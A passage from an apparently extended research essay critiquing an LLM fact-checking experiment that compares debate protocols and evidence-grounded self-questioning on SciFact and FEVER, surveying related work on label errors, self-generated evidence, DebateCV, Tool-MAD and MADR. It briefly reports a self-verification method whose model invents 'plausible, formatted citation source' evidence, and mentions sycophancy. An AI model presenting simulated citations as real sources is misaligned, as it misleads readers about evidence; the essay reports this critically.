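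Some real claims provide the same test because their evidence is out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. An older Wikipedia page would support the claim, but a current model answering from memory would reject it. That answer would be factually correct but unfaithful to the supplied page, so the benchmark would count it as wrong.

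### Wrong and doubtful labels

An accuracy score is also limited by the quality of the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including SciFact but not FEVER. Four language models checked each example. When at least one disagreed with the label, three more models judged the dissenting model's reasoning. People then inspected the 344 examples in which all three judges approved of that reasoning.

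The original label was wrong in 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%), and another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true share of errors is probably higher, because a wrong label went unnoticed whenever all four models agreed with it. Human checking was also hard: two annotators reviewed each example, at about four minutes apiece, and their initial agreement was only 52.4%.

SciFact seems relatively clean. Only one of its 90 examples was ambiguous, although the published counts imply that at least two labels changed from supported to unsupported. Seo and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into a single label, so their check could not detect cases where one had been mistaken for the other. This is a significant gap for debate experiments because a persuasive objection can lead a judge to switch from one to the other.

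Such errors can change how systems rank. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, ranked second of nine systems on the original examples. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, it ranked fifth, behind several larger models. They excluded the four models used to find the errors from this ranking, but a procedure that starts from language models' objections may still favour systems that reason like those models.

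Random label errors usually make two methods look more alike. With two labels and 6.7% of them wrong at random, a true difference of 10 points in accuracy would appear as 8.7 points. This would matter for DebateCV's loss of 7.1 points on SciFact, which is already uncertain. Label errors cannot explain why SocraSynth's SFS fell so much less on FEVER, because SFS does not use the label.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automated factuality measures misjudge the overall accuracy of systems by amounts that vary from one system to another, so a constant correction would not fix them. Its analysis treats the human labels as accurate, which it acknowledges as a limitation. If SFS has the same weakness, some of the difference between SciFact and FEVER could come from the entailment model making different mistakes on abstracts and encyclopedia pages. Checking a sample of the model's judgements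 by hand on both benchmarks would show how much of the difference comes from these mistakes.

### How well results carry over

Earlier work on trained fact-checkers suggests that results can differ between benchmarks. *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (2023) trained models on one of 11 datasets and tested them on another. Further training on a few examples from the second dataset substantially improved their performance, so the first dataset had not taught them everything they needed for the second.

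*MultiVerS* (2021) compared SciFact with two collections of health claims, HealthVer and COVIDFact. Models trained on COVIDFact did well on SciFact, but models trained on SciFact did poorly on COVIDFact. SciFact appeared to be the easiest of the three to transfer to, possibly because each of its claims is about a single finding. A method that works on SciFact may therefore struggle with claims that people have not already simplified.

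Large models not trained on a benchmark have a milder version of the same problem. Seo and colleagues tested 12 of them with an instruction alone and then with nine worked examples, and 11 did better with the examples. The researchers suspect that a written instruction cannot cover all the unusual cases in fact-checking. They also suggest that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases. A prompt that matches SciFact's conventions might therefore make the same model less accurate on FEVER.

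Shin's experiment compares two procedures, and the number of benchmarks matters more than the number of claims for judging whether the result would hold elsewhere. The 1,000 FEVER claims give a fairly precise estimate for FEVER, but they share one source of evidence and one method of writing claims. The experiment provides only two observations for predicting the effect of debate on a new collection, −1.12 and −0.091. If the two benchmarks were a random sample of all such collections, a standard 95% interval for the average effect would run from about −7 to +6, which is too wide to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

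## What changes when a model writes its own evidence?

EGSR is meant to keep reasoning faithful by making a model return to outside evidence. In the SciFact experiment, it retrieved research abstracts, but on FEVER, GPT-4o wrote the passages itself and then reasoned from them. The advantages Shin had reported for EGSR on SciFact did not reappear on FEVER. Faithfulness scores are hard to interpret when a model writes its own evidence, because it can write a false passage and then be perfectly faithful to it.

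### How EGSR checks a claim

EGSR runs for up to three iterations. An appendix to the preprint lists the steps in each one:

1. GPT-4o writes one question. The questions cycle through six types: asking for clarification, probing an assumption, demanding evidence, seeking a counterexample, exploring an implication and evaluating the inquiry itself.
2. A search returns the five passages that best match the question.
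3. EGSR scores whether those passages are sufficient.
4. GPT-4o answers the question from the five passages alone, without seeing the original claim or its own earlier reasoning.
5. EGSR updates its verdict and decides whether to stop. It stops when two of three conditions hold: the sufficiency score is at least 0.75, the verdict is stable, and the confidence gap (presumably between the two leading verdicts) is above 0.20.

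For the claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies, the question might be how the drug affected adult flies' lifespan. GPT-4o would answer from the abstracts that the flies lived longer, and EGSR would then compare this answer with the claim. Hiding the claim during the fourth step should make the model less likely to read the passages as confirming it.

About 90% of runs stop after one iteration, so EGSR usually asks only one question. If the cycle always starts with clarification, then for most claims EGSR never demands evidence or looks for counterexamples. Shin takes the early stopping as a sign that the first passages are typically sufficient, but EGSR gave the wrong verdict on 51.8% of the SciFact claims. If the 90% figure applies to SciFact, at least about 42% of all claims ended after one iteration with a wrong verdict, so passing the stopping test is weak evidence that the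 verdict is right.

Early stopping also weakens the theoretical case for EGSR. Shin proves that if each round keeps the previous output and adds material drawn from the evidence, the mutual information between evidence and output cannot fall. The result is correct, since adding text cannot remove information from the text already there, but a process that normally ends after one round has little chance to accumulate information. Shin also plots EGSR's faithfulness rising from round to round. If only a tenth of the runs go past the first round, the later points in that plot are based on about 30 SciFact claims.

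The preprint's main text describes a different procedure, with three roles. A Debater reasons from the claim and the evidence, a Questioner picks out statements that look weak, and a Checker consults the evidence again and removes or qualifies whatever lacks support. Removing statements breaks the theorem's condition that each round keep the previous output. The pseudocode gives another version, in which the Checker runs an entailment test on each answer and stops once all pass. Entailment is also half of the SFS formula. If EGSR used this version, it selected its text with much the same test that later scored it, and part of its advantage over debate may come from that overlap.

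On FEVER, the second step changed so that GPT-4o generated the pool of passages. Shin says this was done to match the cost of the 12 conditions outside the EGSR family. That explanation is odd, because Shin elsewhere describes the cost of EGSR with retrieval as comparable to that of standard debate, and the results table contains no measured cost for it. The change also undoes the safeguard in the fourth step, because restricting a model to five passages separates its answer from its prior beliefs only if the passages came from a source other than the model.

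Three preregistered predictions about EGSR held on SciFact. It had a higher SFS than internal self-questioning (H4) and SocraSynth (H5), and it cited more than 55% of the supplied passages (H6). Shin writes that the FEVER replication does not reproduce these results but gives no scores, so the differences may have shrunk, vanished or reversed. Shin acknowledges that the FEVER version is closer to "Socratic self-questioning with self-generated evidence" than to the original protocol. Under the preprint's own theory, the FEVER version is a closed system, because passages that a model writes from a claim and its own parameters add no new information about Wikipedia's contents.

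### A false passage and a faithful argument

Consider the false claim that Tim Roth is an American actor. Wikipedia describes him as English. Suppose his many American films lead GPT-4o to write a passage stating that he is an American actor who appeared in *Reservoir Dogs*. It then reasons that he is American and appeared in *Reservoir Dogs*, so the claim is supported. If on another run it gets his nationality right and writes that he is an English actor who appeared in the same film, it concludes that the claim is refuted.

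The table shows how SFS might score both runs, using made-up similarities of 0.9 for the statement about nationality and 0.8 for the one about the film. The Wikipedia evidence is a single sentence that gives his nationality but does not mention the film.

| What the model writes and repeats | Verdict | SFS against its own passage | SFS against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is American and was in *Reservoir Dogs* | Supported (wrong) | 0.85 | 0 |
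| He is English and was in *Reservoir Dogs* | Refuted (right) | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The model scores 0.85 against its own passage whether it is right or wrong, because the score measures only whether its reasoning agrees with that passage. Scoring against Wikipedia exposes the error, but it also gives no credit for the true statement about the film, since the Wikipedia sentence doesn't mention it.

The bias can therefore raise or lower EGSR's scores. If Shin scored the FEVER version of EGSR against its own passages, the scores are probably too high compared with those of a protocol that had to follow an outside source. If Shin used FEVER's annotated evidence, they are probably too low, because EGSR had to match sentences it had never seen, while a protocol that received those sentences could quote them.

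The preprint does not report which evidence the FEVER scores used, and the clues conflict. Shin defines SFS as support from externally provided evidence, which suggests that the scores used the annotated sentences. The failure to reproduce EGSR's advantages also suggests this, since scoring EGSR against its own passages should have made those advantages easier to find. However, the parallel version of EGSR scored slightly higher than the sequential one on FEVER, which would make sense if EGSR's own passages were the standard. The parallel version asks several questions at once, so it probably generates more passages, and because SFS gives each statement its best score against any passage, extra passages can raise a statement's score but not lower it.

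A similar ambiguity affects SciFact. According to one appendix, EGSR retrieved passages from SciFact's collection of 5,183 abstracts, but a proof in another appendix describes retrieval from the same evidence set that defines faithfulness. The set used for scoring must have been much smaller than the full collection, because EGSR cited 61% of it, which would otherwise mean more than 3,100 abstracts. It could have been the evidence supplied with the claim or the passages that each protocol retrieved. In the second case, different conditions were held to different standards.

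### Did outside evidence make the difference on SciFact?

Shin relies mainly on the gap between EGSR (0.343) and internal self-questioning (0.308) to argue that outside evidence matters. The gap is substantial relative to how much it varies between claims (Cohen's *d* = 0.71), and EGSR was also more accurate (48.2% against 35.3%).

But the two procedures differ in more than their access to evidence. EGSR also hides the claim while the model answers, tests whether the evidence is sufficient and has its own stopping rule. In an appendix on sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, Shin attributes the same 0.035 gap to EGSR having the model evaluate, whereas internal self-questioning is conversational. Either explanation, or both, could be right, but the experiment cannot separate them.

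Two other pairs of conditions also compare a protocol with and without retrieval:

| Protocol | SFS without retrieval | SFS with retrieval | Change in SFS | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.349 | 0.301 | −0.048 | −10.7 points |
| SocraSynth (two-sided debate) | 0.213 | 0.204 | −0.009 | +1.3 points |
| Self-questioning | 0.308 | 0.343 (EGSR) | +0.035 | +12.9 points |

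Retrieval lowered SFS by an average of 0.007 across the three pairs. It made the single prompt less faithful and less accurate, and left debate roughly unchanged. The single prompt probably declined partly because it already had good evidence, so adding abstracts about related drugs or diseases would give the model more to misread. Statements based on the new abstracts might also get no credit if the score used only the original ones.

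Shin could reply that a single search at the start is different from consulting the evidence throughout. The theory depends on whether evidence enters again after the reasoning has begun, and the retrieval added to debate may not have supplied any at that stage. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves only one comparison in support of the theory, and the methods in that comparison also differ in the other ways already described.

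Self-refinement fits the theory less well. In Socratic Self-Refine, a method from Salesforce researchers, one model estimates its confidence in each step of its reasoning and rewrites the weakest step. It consults no outside source, so it is the kind of closed loop that Shin expects to become less faithful to the evidence. Its SFS was 0.333, which is 95% of the single prompt's score and 0.010 below EGSR's. But its accuracy was 21.1%. Like UDPO's, this is below chance and may reflect a parsing fault. If the verdicts were parsed correctly, the method produced text that was nearly as well supported as EGSR's but reached the wrong label almost four times out of five.

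In the last of these conditions, Shin added adversarial passages to EGSR's evidence. SFS fell 5.5%, from 0.343 to 0.324, and accuracy barely moved (48.3% against 48.2%). Shin calls this robust, but if the adversarial passages became part of the evidence used for scoring, a model that repeated their claims as true would keep a high SFS. The steady accuracy is better evidence that the passages did little harm, although accuracy would also stay steady if the verdicts depended only weakly on any evidence. The preprint does not describe how many passages were adversarial or how plausible they were.

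Shin predicted that EGSR would keep at least 90% of its SFS under this attack and reports the prediction as confirmed, with a *p*-value of 0.018. That is above the preprint's threshold of 0.01 for this family of tests. The result would probably pass under the full Holm procedure, the correction Shin names, which uses looser thresholds for the larger *p*-values in a family.

### Generated passages against retrieved ones

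Researchers were asking models to write their own background material before anyone studied its effect on debate. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, prompted InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to write a document about a question and then answer from that document. They also tried this on FEVER:

| What InstructGPT read before judging a FEVER claim | Accuracy |
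|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% |
| Passages found by BM25, a word-matching search method | 78.7% |
| A document it had written itself | 80.4% |
| Passages found by Contriever, a neural search method | 80.4% |
| Google results | 82.9% |

Writing a document raised accuracy by 2.8 points even though the model received no new information. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document resembles the text prediction the model was trained on, so it draws out knowledge that a direct question misses. However, the experiment measured accuracy rather than faithfulness to the evidence, and the model reached 77.6% on FEVER from memory, with no documents.

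Yu and colleagues also found that a model asked for several documents on one question tends to repeat itself. They had to vary the examples in the prompt to get documents with different content. For a system like EGSR on FEVER, five self-written passages may therefore all say the same thing, and if the first contains an error, the other four may seem to corroborate it.

Adding a generated passage to a retrieved one can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models one generated and one retrieved passage for each question, in random order and at nearly equal length. They kept only the questions for which exactly one of the passages, read alone, led the model to the right answer. Given both passages, GPT-4 correctly answered 91.3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when the generated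 passage was the one that led to the right answer, but 17.7% when the retrieved passage was. GPT-4 had answered all the questions in the second group correctly from the retrieved passage alone, so adding its own passage led it to get more than four in five of them wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that models preferred their own generated passages to retrieved ones even when the generated passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Agreement with what a model already believes therefore explains the preference less well than two other properties of generated passages. They resemble the question more closely, and they are complete, whereas search systems cut documents into chunks that may begin or end mid-thought. Models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. The study selected only cases where the sources conflicted, roughly a fifth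 of the original questions, so the figures measure how models handle disagreement between sources and not their overall accuracy.

Despite these findings, some later systems treat a model's own text as verification. The method in *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) has a model write questions about its answer, judge each one from memory, and produce a piece of evidence with a "plausible, formatted citation source". The paper describes this stage as simulated and notes that a real application could use a search engine instead, but a reader of the finished answer may not know the evidence was simulated. In the Tim Roth example, the false passage would come with a reference that nobody had looked up.

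Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, examined self-written evidence for medical claims, including some from SciFact. Their models received a claim and returned a verdict, a passage of evidence and an explanation, either from memory or with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Two biotechnology students then rated 100 outputs. They agreed on whether the evidence was supported in 56 cases, and judged it at least partly supported in only 11 of those. This figure is alarming, but it is uncertain because agreement between the students was modest (a kappa of 0.391) and the sample mixed several kinds of system. The students also judged only 18.8% of the verdicts correct where they agreed, far below the systems' average accuracy of 40% to 50% on the full test set. They may have been stricter than the benchmark, or the sample may have been unusually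 poor.

Deka and Singh also compared three evidence conditions for models that returned only a label. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) made the same comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a far newer model than GPT-4o, using the same prompt each time. Macro-F1, in the first row, is the average of the scores for each label, and a label's score is lower when the model misses it or applies it wrongly.

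| Models and claims | Claim alone | Retrieved evidence | Annotated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only models, 1,752 health claims (macro-F1) | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 63 AVeriTeC claims (accuracy) | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 55 ClimateCheck claims (accuracy) | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |

Good evidence nearly doubled the scores of the label-only models, while retrieved evidence barely helped on average. Retrieval raised their macro-F1 from 0.291 to 0.486 on SciFact but lowered it from 0.257 to 0.224 on PUBHEALTH, a collection of public-health claims. PubMed abstracts suit claims about experiments better than claims about news or policy. The gain on SciFact is compatible with the damage that retrieval did to the single prompt in Shin's experiment, because Deka and Singh's models started with no evidence, whereas Shin's single prompt probably started with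 the right abstract.

The AVeriTeC result is more surprising. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 27 fewer correct verdicts out of 63 with retrieved passages than from memory, and only four more with perfect evidence. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck, and its word-matching search method was weak. The gap may also be wider because the model read some of the original fact-checks in training. And if the retrieved passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" would have been a faithful answer but usually wrong by the benchmark's labels, so some of the lost accuracy could be a gain in faithfulness.

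Neither a model's memory nor the context it is given deserves automatic trust. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with a model whose answers were faithful to a forum joke and a satirical article, even though it had the correct information in memory. To study such conflicts, the paper introduces a benchmark called GRACE, which keeps each question fixed and varies only the context, which can be right, missing, wrong or a mixture of right and wrong. The paper predicts that always favouring memory or always favouring the context is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The prediction held for thirteen methods and two underlying models. The paper places the method of Yu and colleagues among those that favour memory and so lose what correct context would have added.

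### Self-critique and VerifyAgent

A model could also check its own passages for mistakes before using them. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) argues that a critic built from the same model as the writer is likely to approve the writer's errors, and that giving the two copies opposing roles can help. A diagram in the paper shows self-critique repeating a plausible claim without independent evidence, which Eze labels a conceptual risk, not an experimental finding.

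VerifyAgent, which Eze built, starts by searching for research papers on a hypothesis. An Advocate and a Skeptic then work separately, one looking for support in the papers and the other for weaknesses. An Arbitrator combines their arguments and marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Every claim marked as supported must come with a 120-character quotation from an abstract. This prevents a model from inventing its source, though a genuine quotation may still not support the claim.

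Eze tested VerifyAgent on 40 hypotheses about AI research, using DeepSeek-R1-32B for every role. An audit classed 21.7% of VerifyAgent's output as hallucinated, compared with 25.9% for a single model that criticised its own work. The difference is well within sampling error (*p* = 0.61). Given the reported uncertainties, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 12. Average entailment between quotations and claims was nearly the same, at 0.338 and 0.340.

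This comparison tested whether assigning separate roles improves grounding when both systems have sources, and it found no clear benefit. Eze describes all the baselines as grounded in the literature, so the self-critic had papers to work from too, and the result does not settle whether self-critique fails without independent evidence. Separate roles did increase the share of claims marked as contested, from 15.4% in a debate where both sides had the same instructions to 22.0% in VerifyAgent. The hypotheses have no agreed answers, so the extra doubt may or may not have been justified.

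VerifyAgent is also a useful comparison for EGSR's early stopping. It halts when its list of claims stops changing, and 36 of its 40 runs halted after one round. This happened because the system asks a researcher for clarification between rounds, and in the experiment the reply was always that no further context was available. By Eze's definition, 77.5% of the runs ended prematurely, with more than 30% of their claims unresolved. A stable verdict after one pass may therefore reflect either sufficient evidence or a lack of new information.

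### The missing experiment

A researcher would need to vary the protocol and the evidence independently to separate their effects. Four protocols would cover the main explanations for Shin's results: a single prompt, a two-sided debate, a consensus debate and self-questioning. Each would run with no evidence, with passages written by the model, with retrieved passages and with passages selected by human annotators. EGSR and internal self-questioning would then be the same protocol with different evidence, unlike in the original experiment. Testing all sixteen combinations on 300 claims would take 4,800 runs, as many as Shin carried out on SciFact.

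Every protocol should receive the same passages for a given claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares three language models on scientific claims and gives each the same five sentences from a stored search. Deka and Singh stored their PubMed results for the same reason. Passages that a model writes itself could be stored too, with one set per claim. The stored pool should be larger than the five passages a protocol reads at once, because EGSR needs some freedom to choose passages that fit its questions, as do debating systems such as Tool-MAD that search while they argue.

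The researcher would then score every output against the human-annotated evidence, regardless of what the model had read. A second score, against the passages the model did read, would help show where an error came from. The false argument about Tim Roth would score badly against the annotated evidence but well against the passage the model read, which suggests that the error came from the passage. Bad scores on both would suggest that the error came from the model's reasoning. For the consensus debate, the researcher would score the final messages as well as the vote.

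The explanations for low faithfulness in debate predict different results. If debaters lose faithfulness because they cannot return to the evidence, the gap between debate and a single prompt should mostly close when every round's prompt includes the annotated passages. If the cause is the instruction to argue a side, two-sided debate should be less faithful than the single prompt with every source of evidence, even the best. If models defer to their own writing, as the results of Tan and colleagues suggest, errors in passages they wrote should persist under all four protocols. Adding passages written by a different model would show whether models defer to their own passages because they wrote them or only because of the style.

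The choice of entailment model could change the answer. Deka and Singh used four such models to test whether reference evidence entailed the evidence their systems had generated. The share that passed was 67.2% with one model, 7.6% with another, and 24.5% with a version of DeBERTa-v3, the model family that SFS uses. Manual checks of these judgements should therefore cover each source of evidence separately, because self-written passages differ in style from abstracts. Claims for which the annotators found no evidence would need a separate analysis, since there is no human-selected passage to score them against.

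## What do other debate systems show on other benchmarks?

Several research teams have built debating fact-checkers that beat single models, which seems to conflict with Shin's results on SciFact. But much of their advantage comes from extra training or extra evidence, and most of the teams measured only accuracy. Only one team had people check whether explanations were faithful to the evidence, in a 2024 test on 20 claims.

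### Moderators that default to neutral verdicts

In tests of DebateCV by He and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4o-mini argued for and against each of the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC, the benchmark drawn from published fact-checks. Each debate ran for up to three rounds, and a moderator gave the verdict. In one condition, the debaters and moderator received evidence that human annotators had collected. In two others, they received passages found by HerO and InFact, two of the leading systems in an AVeriTeC competition. The evidence stays in their instructions throughout, so they can look back at it in any round, and Shin's theorem about closed debates therefore does not apply.

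Moderators without special training usually did worse than the same model working alone with a step-by-step prompt. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when working alone, then its accuracy as moderator.

| Model giving the verdict | Annotated evidence | HerO's passages | InFact's passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% → 78.8% | 63.8% → 65.4% | 66.6% → 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% → 74.6% | 62.8% → 54.8% | 65.8% → 61.2% |
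| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% → 66.6% | 62.4% → 53.8% | 65.0% → 56.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% → 61.4% | 62.6% → 54.2% | 65.4% → 56.0% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and accuracy fell most for the small models. Many of the errors were neutral verdicts. With HerO's passages, the Llama moderator had a false positive rate of 25.0% for "not enough evidence" and 6.3% for "conflicting evidence". He and colleagues suggest that this is because the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. They also prompt the moderator to note any evidence missing from either side's case, which may make it more likely to call the evidence insufficient.

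The same moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled after one round, 38% of those it settled after two and 31% of those that went to three. The harder claims probably took longer, so this does not prove that longer debates cause mistakes.

### Training on synthetic debates

To train a better moderator, He and colleagues ran the untrained system on 3,068 AVeriTeC training claims with annotated evidence. It gave the wrong verdict on 936 of them. For each of these, GPT-4o received the transcript and the correct label and wrote a justification leading from the transcript to the label. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen to read a transcript and produce the correct verdict with its justification.

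Training raised the Llama moderator's accuracy from 66.6% to 83.4% with annotated evidence and from 53.8% to 72.8% with HerO's passages. Its false positive rates for the two neutral labels fell to 0.4% and 1.1%. These rates would also be low if the moderator had almost stopped giving neutral verdicts, and He and colleagues do not report how often it recognised claims that deserved one. It recognised at least one, the claim that the premier of Victoria, Australia, had sold water rights to China. Both debaters speculated from indirect evidence, but the moderator correctly answered that there was not enough evidence.

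HerO is the fairest baseline because it is also a small model fine-tuned on AVeriTeC's training claims but does not debate. DebateCV with Llama beat HerO with Llama by 3.0 points with annotated evidence, 2.6 with HerO's own passages and 5.8 with InFact's. Accuracy with HerO's passages was still 72.6% when the debaters also used Llama, so stronger debaters do not explain DebateCV's lead.

However, the advantage depends on the examples GPT-4o corrected. When He and colleagues trained without them, accuracy with HerO's passages dropped to 63.0%, below HerO's 70.2%. A useful baseline would be a single model trained, without any debate, on justifications that GPT-4o had corrected in the same way, but the paper doesn't include one. The trained moderator settled about two-thirds of the claims after a single exchange, so long debates are not the source of the gain.

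In one case, DebateCV avoided an error that HerO and the single-model baseline both made. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. HerO and the baseline accepted it because parliament had rejected amendments that would have required such care. DebateCV's negative debater pointed out that the law already contained this duty and that parliament had rejected the amendments as redundant. The moderator correctly refuted the claim. Because He and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the method, it is weak evidence of how often debate helps in this way.

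Thirty-six people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications rated justifications from DebateCV and HerO for 50 claims that both systems had judged correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, DebateCV scored 3.67 for its presentation of evidence, against 2.60 for HerO, and it also scored higher on reasoning and on acknowledging uncertainty. The ratings measured how clear and complete the justifications seemed, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, rather than how faithful they were to the evidence. In a separate check of the training data, raters judged whether justifications reflected the debate, so a justification that repeated a debater's unsupported statement could still pass.

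The official AVeriTeC score counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved passages are similar enough in wording to the annotators' evidence, so comparing it with accuracy shows roughly how often a correct verdict lacked good evidence. With HerO's passages, DebateCV scored 54.4% and its accuracy was 72.8%, so about a quarter of its correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence by this test. The share was almost exactly the same for HerO and for GPT-4o alone. The test can reject good passages that are worded differently, but these results give no sign that debate changed how often the system was right without adequate evidence.

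### The SciFact condition with the same name

Shin's "conformity-vote" version of DebateCV cannot be the same design as the original by He et al. The original assigns its two debaters opposite sides, so a vote between them would always be a tie. He et al. do use the word "conformity", but for the untrained moderator's reluctance to choose a winner.

The untrained GPT-4o moderator with annotated evidence is the closest match to Shin's experiment. It scored 2.8 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while the drop in Shin's experiment was 7.1 points. Neither drop is clearly distinguishable from zero, but neither experiment suggests that untrained debate makes GPT-4o more accurate when the evidence is good. We can't infer anything about the trained system from the low faithfulness score Shin reports for untrained debate.

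He et al. also ran a baseline that Shin left out, a vote among three models that had not read each other's answers. With GPT-4o, the vote scored only 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than a single answer.

### Searching again in every round

Tool-MAD, by Jeong and colleagues, is closer to a consensus debate, since its prompts assign no sides and describe agreement on an accurate answer as the goal. One debater searches a store of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web. Each reads the top three documents from its search, then gives an answer. In later rounds, each debater also reads the other's previous answer and may rewrite its search query. If they have not agreed on an answer after three rounds, a judge reads the debate history and decides.

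Rewriting a query can turn up evidence that the first search missed. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott's runs batted in, the first queries returned figures for single seasons, and the debaters answered "not enough info". A query for his career total returned 1,860 and led to the right verdict.

Jeong and colleagues tested 200 random claims from each of the FEVER, AVeriTeC, FEVEROUS and FAVIQ benchmarks. FEVEROUS uses Wikipedia's tables and lists as evidence, as well as its text. FAVIQ derives its claims from questions people asked when looking for information. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4o-mini.

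| Method | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, step-by-step prompt | 66.5% | 31.0% | 67.0% | 33.5% |
| Debate without search (MAD) | 71.0% | 36.5% | 68.0% | 36.0% |
| One search, then debate (MADKE) | 72.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Tool-MAD with two Wikipedia searchers | 67.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 73.0% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

Most of the improvement came from searching before the debate, as MADKE does, which raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 68.0%. Tool-MAD added another 3.0 points. Each of Tool-MAD's scores is based on 200 claims and has a margin of error of about six points, so its lead over MADKE on any one benchmark could be due to chance. With Llama-3.3-70B, Tool-MAD led by an average of 17.5 points, but MADKE did worse than Llama did without debate or search.

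Repeated search does not seem to be Tool-MAD's main advantage. With two Wikipedia searchers, Tool-MAD was less accurate than MADKE, which searches once. Rewriting queries added between 0 and 2.5 points, or at most five claims per benchmark. Using two different sources added more, an average of 7.8 points over two Wikipedia searchers. Part of that gain could come from answers already on the web, since fact-checks of the AVeriTeC claims were published years ago and Jeong and colleagues describe no filter to keep them out of the search results.

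Live search can also make a sound verdict count as wrong. For a claim about the police department in Fort Myers, Florida, the web debater found that the chief had recently died, which implied the claim was false. The benchmark still used an earlier label of "supported".

Jeong and colleagues also used two medical benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Tool-MAD scored 77.0% and MADKE scored 74.0%. On PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, Tool-MAD scored 29.0%. This was the highest score among the three debate systems, but it was below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

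### A score that steers the verdict

After every round of a Tool-MAD debate, a language model gives each debater's answer a RAGAS faithfulness score, based on the documents that debater retrieved. A second score, answer relevance, measures how directly the answer addresses the claim. The debate ends early only if both debaters give the same verdict and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If it reaches the last round, the judge's prompt includes each debater's average scores and a note that higher means more reliable.

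Jeong and colleagues report that correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones on all four benchmarks. They also found that the system was more accurate on every benchmark when it used the scores than when it ignored them, by up to 4.5 points on FAVIQ. Accuracy is a fair test of whether the scores are useful, because the labels come from people and the scores cannot influence them.

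The scores are much weaker evidence that the final answers are faithful. A system that keeps going until a score passes a threshold will tend to finish with high scores, including some that are high by mistake. If the scorer wrongly passes 20% of poorly supported answers and its mistakes are independent, a debater that gives such an answer in all three rounds has a 49% chance of passing at least once. Tool-MAD requires both debaters to pass in the same round, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

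The score also compares each answer only with the documents that the same debater found. Two debaters with conflicting documents can give opposite verdicts and both score 1.0, in which case the scores don't help choose between them. In a dispute over the classification of *Stomatochaeta*, the Wikipedia debater supported the claim and the web debater rejected it. Tool-MAD followed the web debater because its scores were higher. Those scores show that the web debater's answer matched its documents more closely, but they don't show that its documents were better.

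An independent test would need a measure that Tool-MAD never uses, such as human judgements of whether annotated evidence supports the final answer. Until someone runs one, Tool-MAD's high scores mainly show that it meets its own stopping rule.

### Debating the explanation

*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distrust a language model's ratings of faithfulness. It describes an earlier system, MADR, which uses debate to correct explanations instead of verdicts. One model writes an explanation from a claim and its evidence. Two debaters then look for errors in it, one with a list of nine error types and the other without. They read and revise each other's feedback until a judge finds that they agree. Another model then rewrites the explanation.

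For example, one explanation credited a list of jokes to "Fritz Foxworthy". According to the evidence, Fritz Edmunds compiled the list, and the wrong name combined his with that of the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. Both debaters caught the mistake, and the revised explanation credited Edmunds.

Kim and colleagues tested MADR with GPT-3.5 on the 445 test claims of PolitiHop, a benchmark whose claims need several pieces of evidence. GPT-4 Turbo rated faithfulness on a scale up to 5, using four versions of the instructions. Every method averaged between 4.70 and 4.99, and MADR ranked first on two of the four. Human annotators checking explanations for 20 claims were far less generous:

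| Method | Faithful explanations | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 20% | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5% | 42 |
| One model revising its own text | 20% | 32 |
| MADR | 30% | 17 |

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings barely correlated with the human ones. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.008 and 0.150. GPT-4 Turbo is old and current models may be better judges, but a scorer this poor would make a threshold like Tool-MAD's almost meaningless.

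MADR's lead over the single prompt is only two explanations out of 20, which could easily be chance. The fall in errors from 25 to 17 is a little more encouraging. It is compatible with the view that debate can improve faithfulness when the debaters' job is to find unsupported statements and they can see the evidence throughout. Shin's debaters had a different job. The low score for step-by-step reasoning is consistent with Shin's finding that a single model became less faithful when it reasoned at greater length.

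### Adding retrieval to a formal debate

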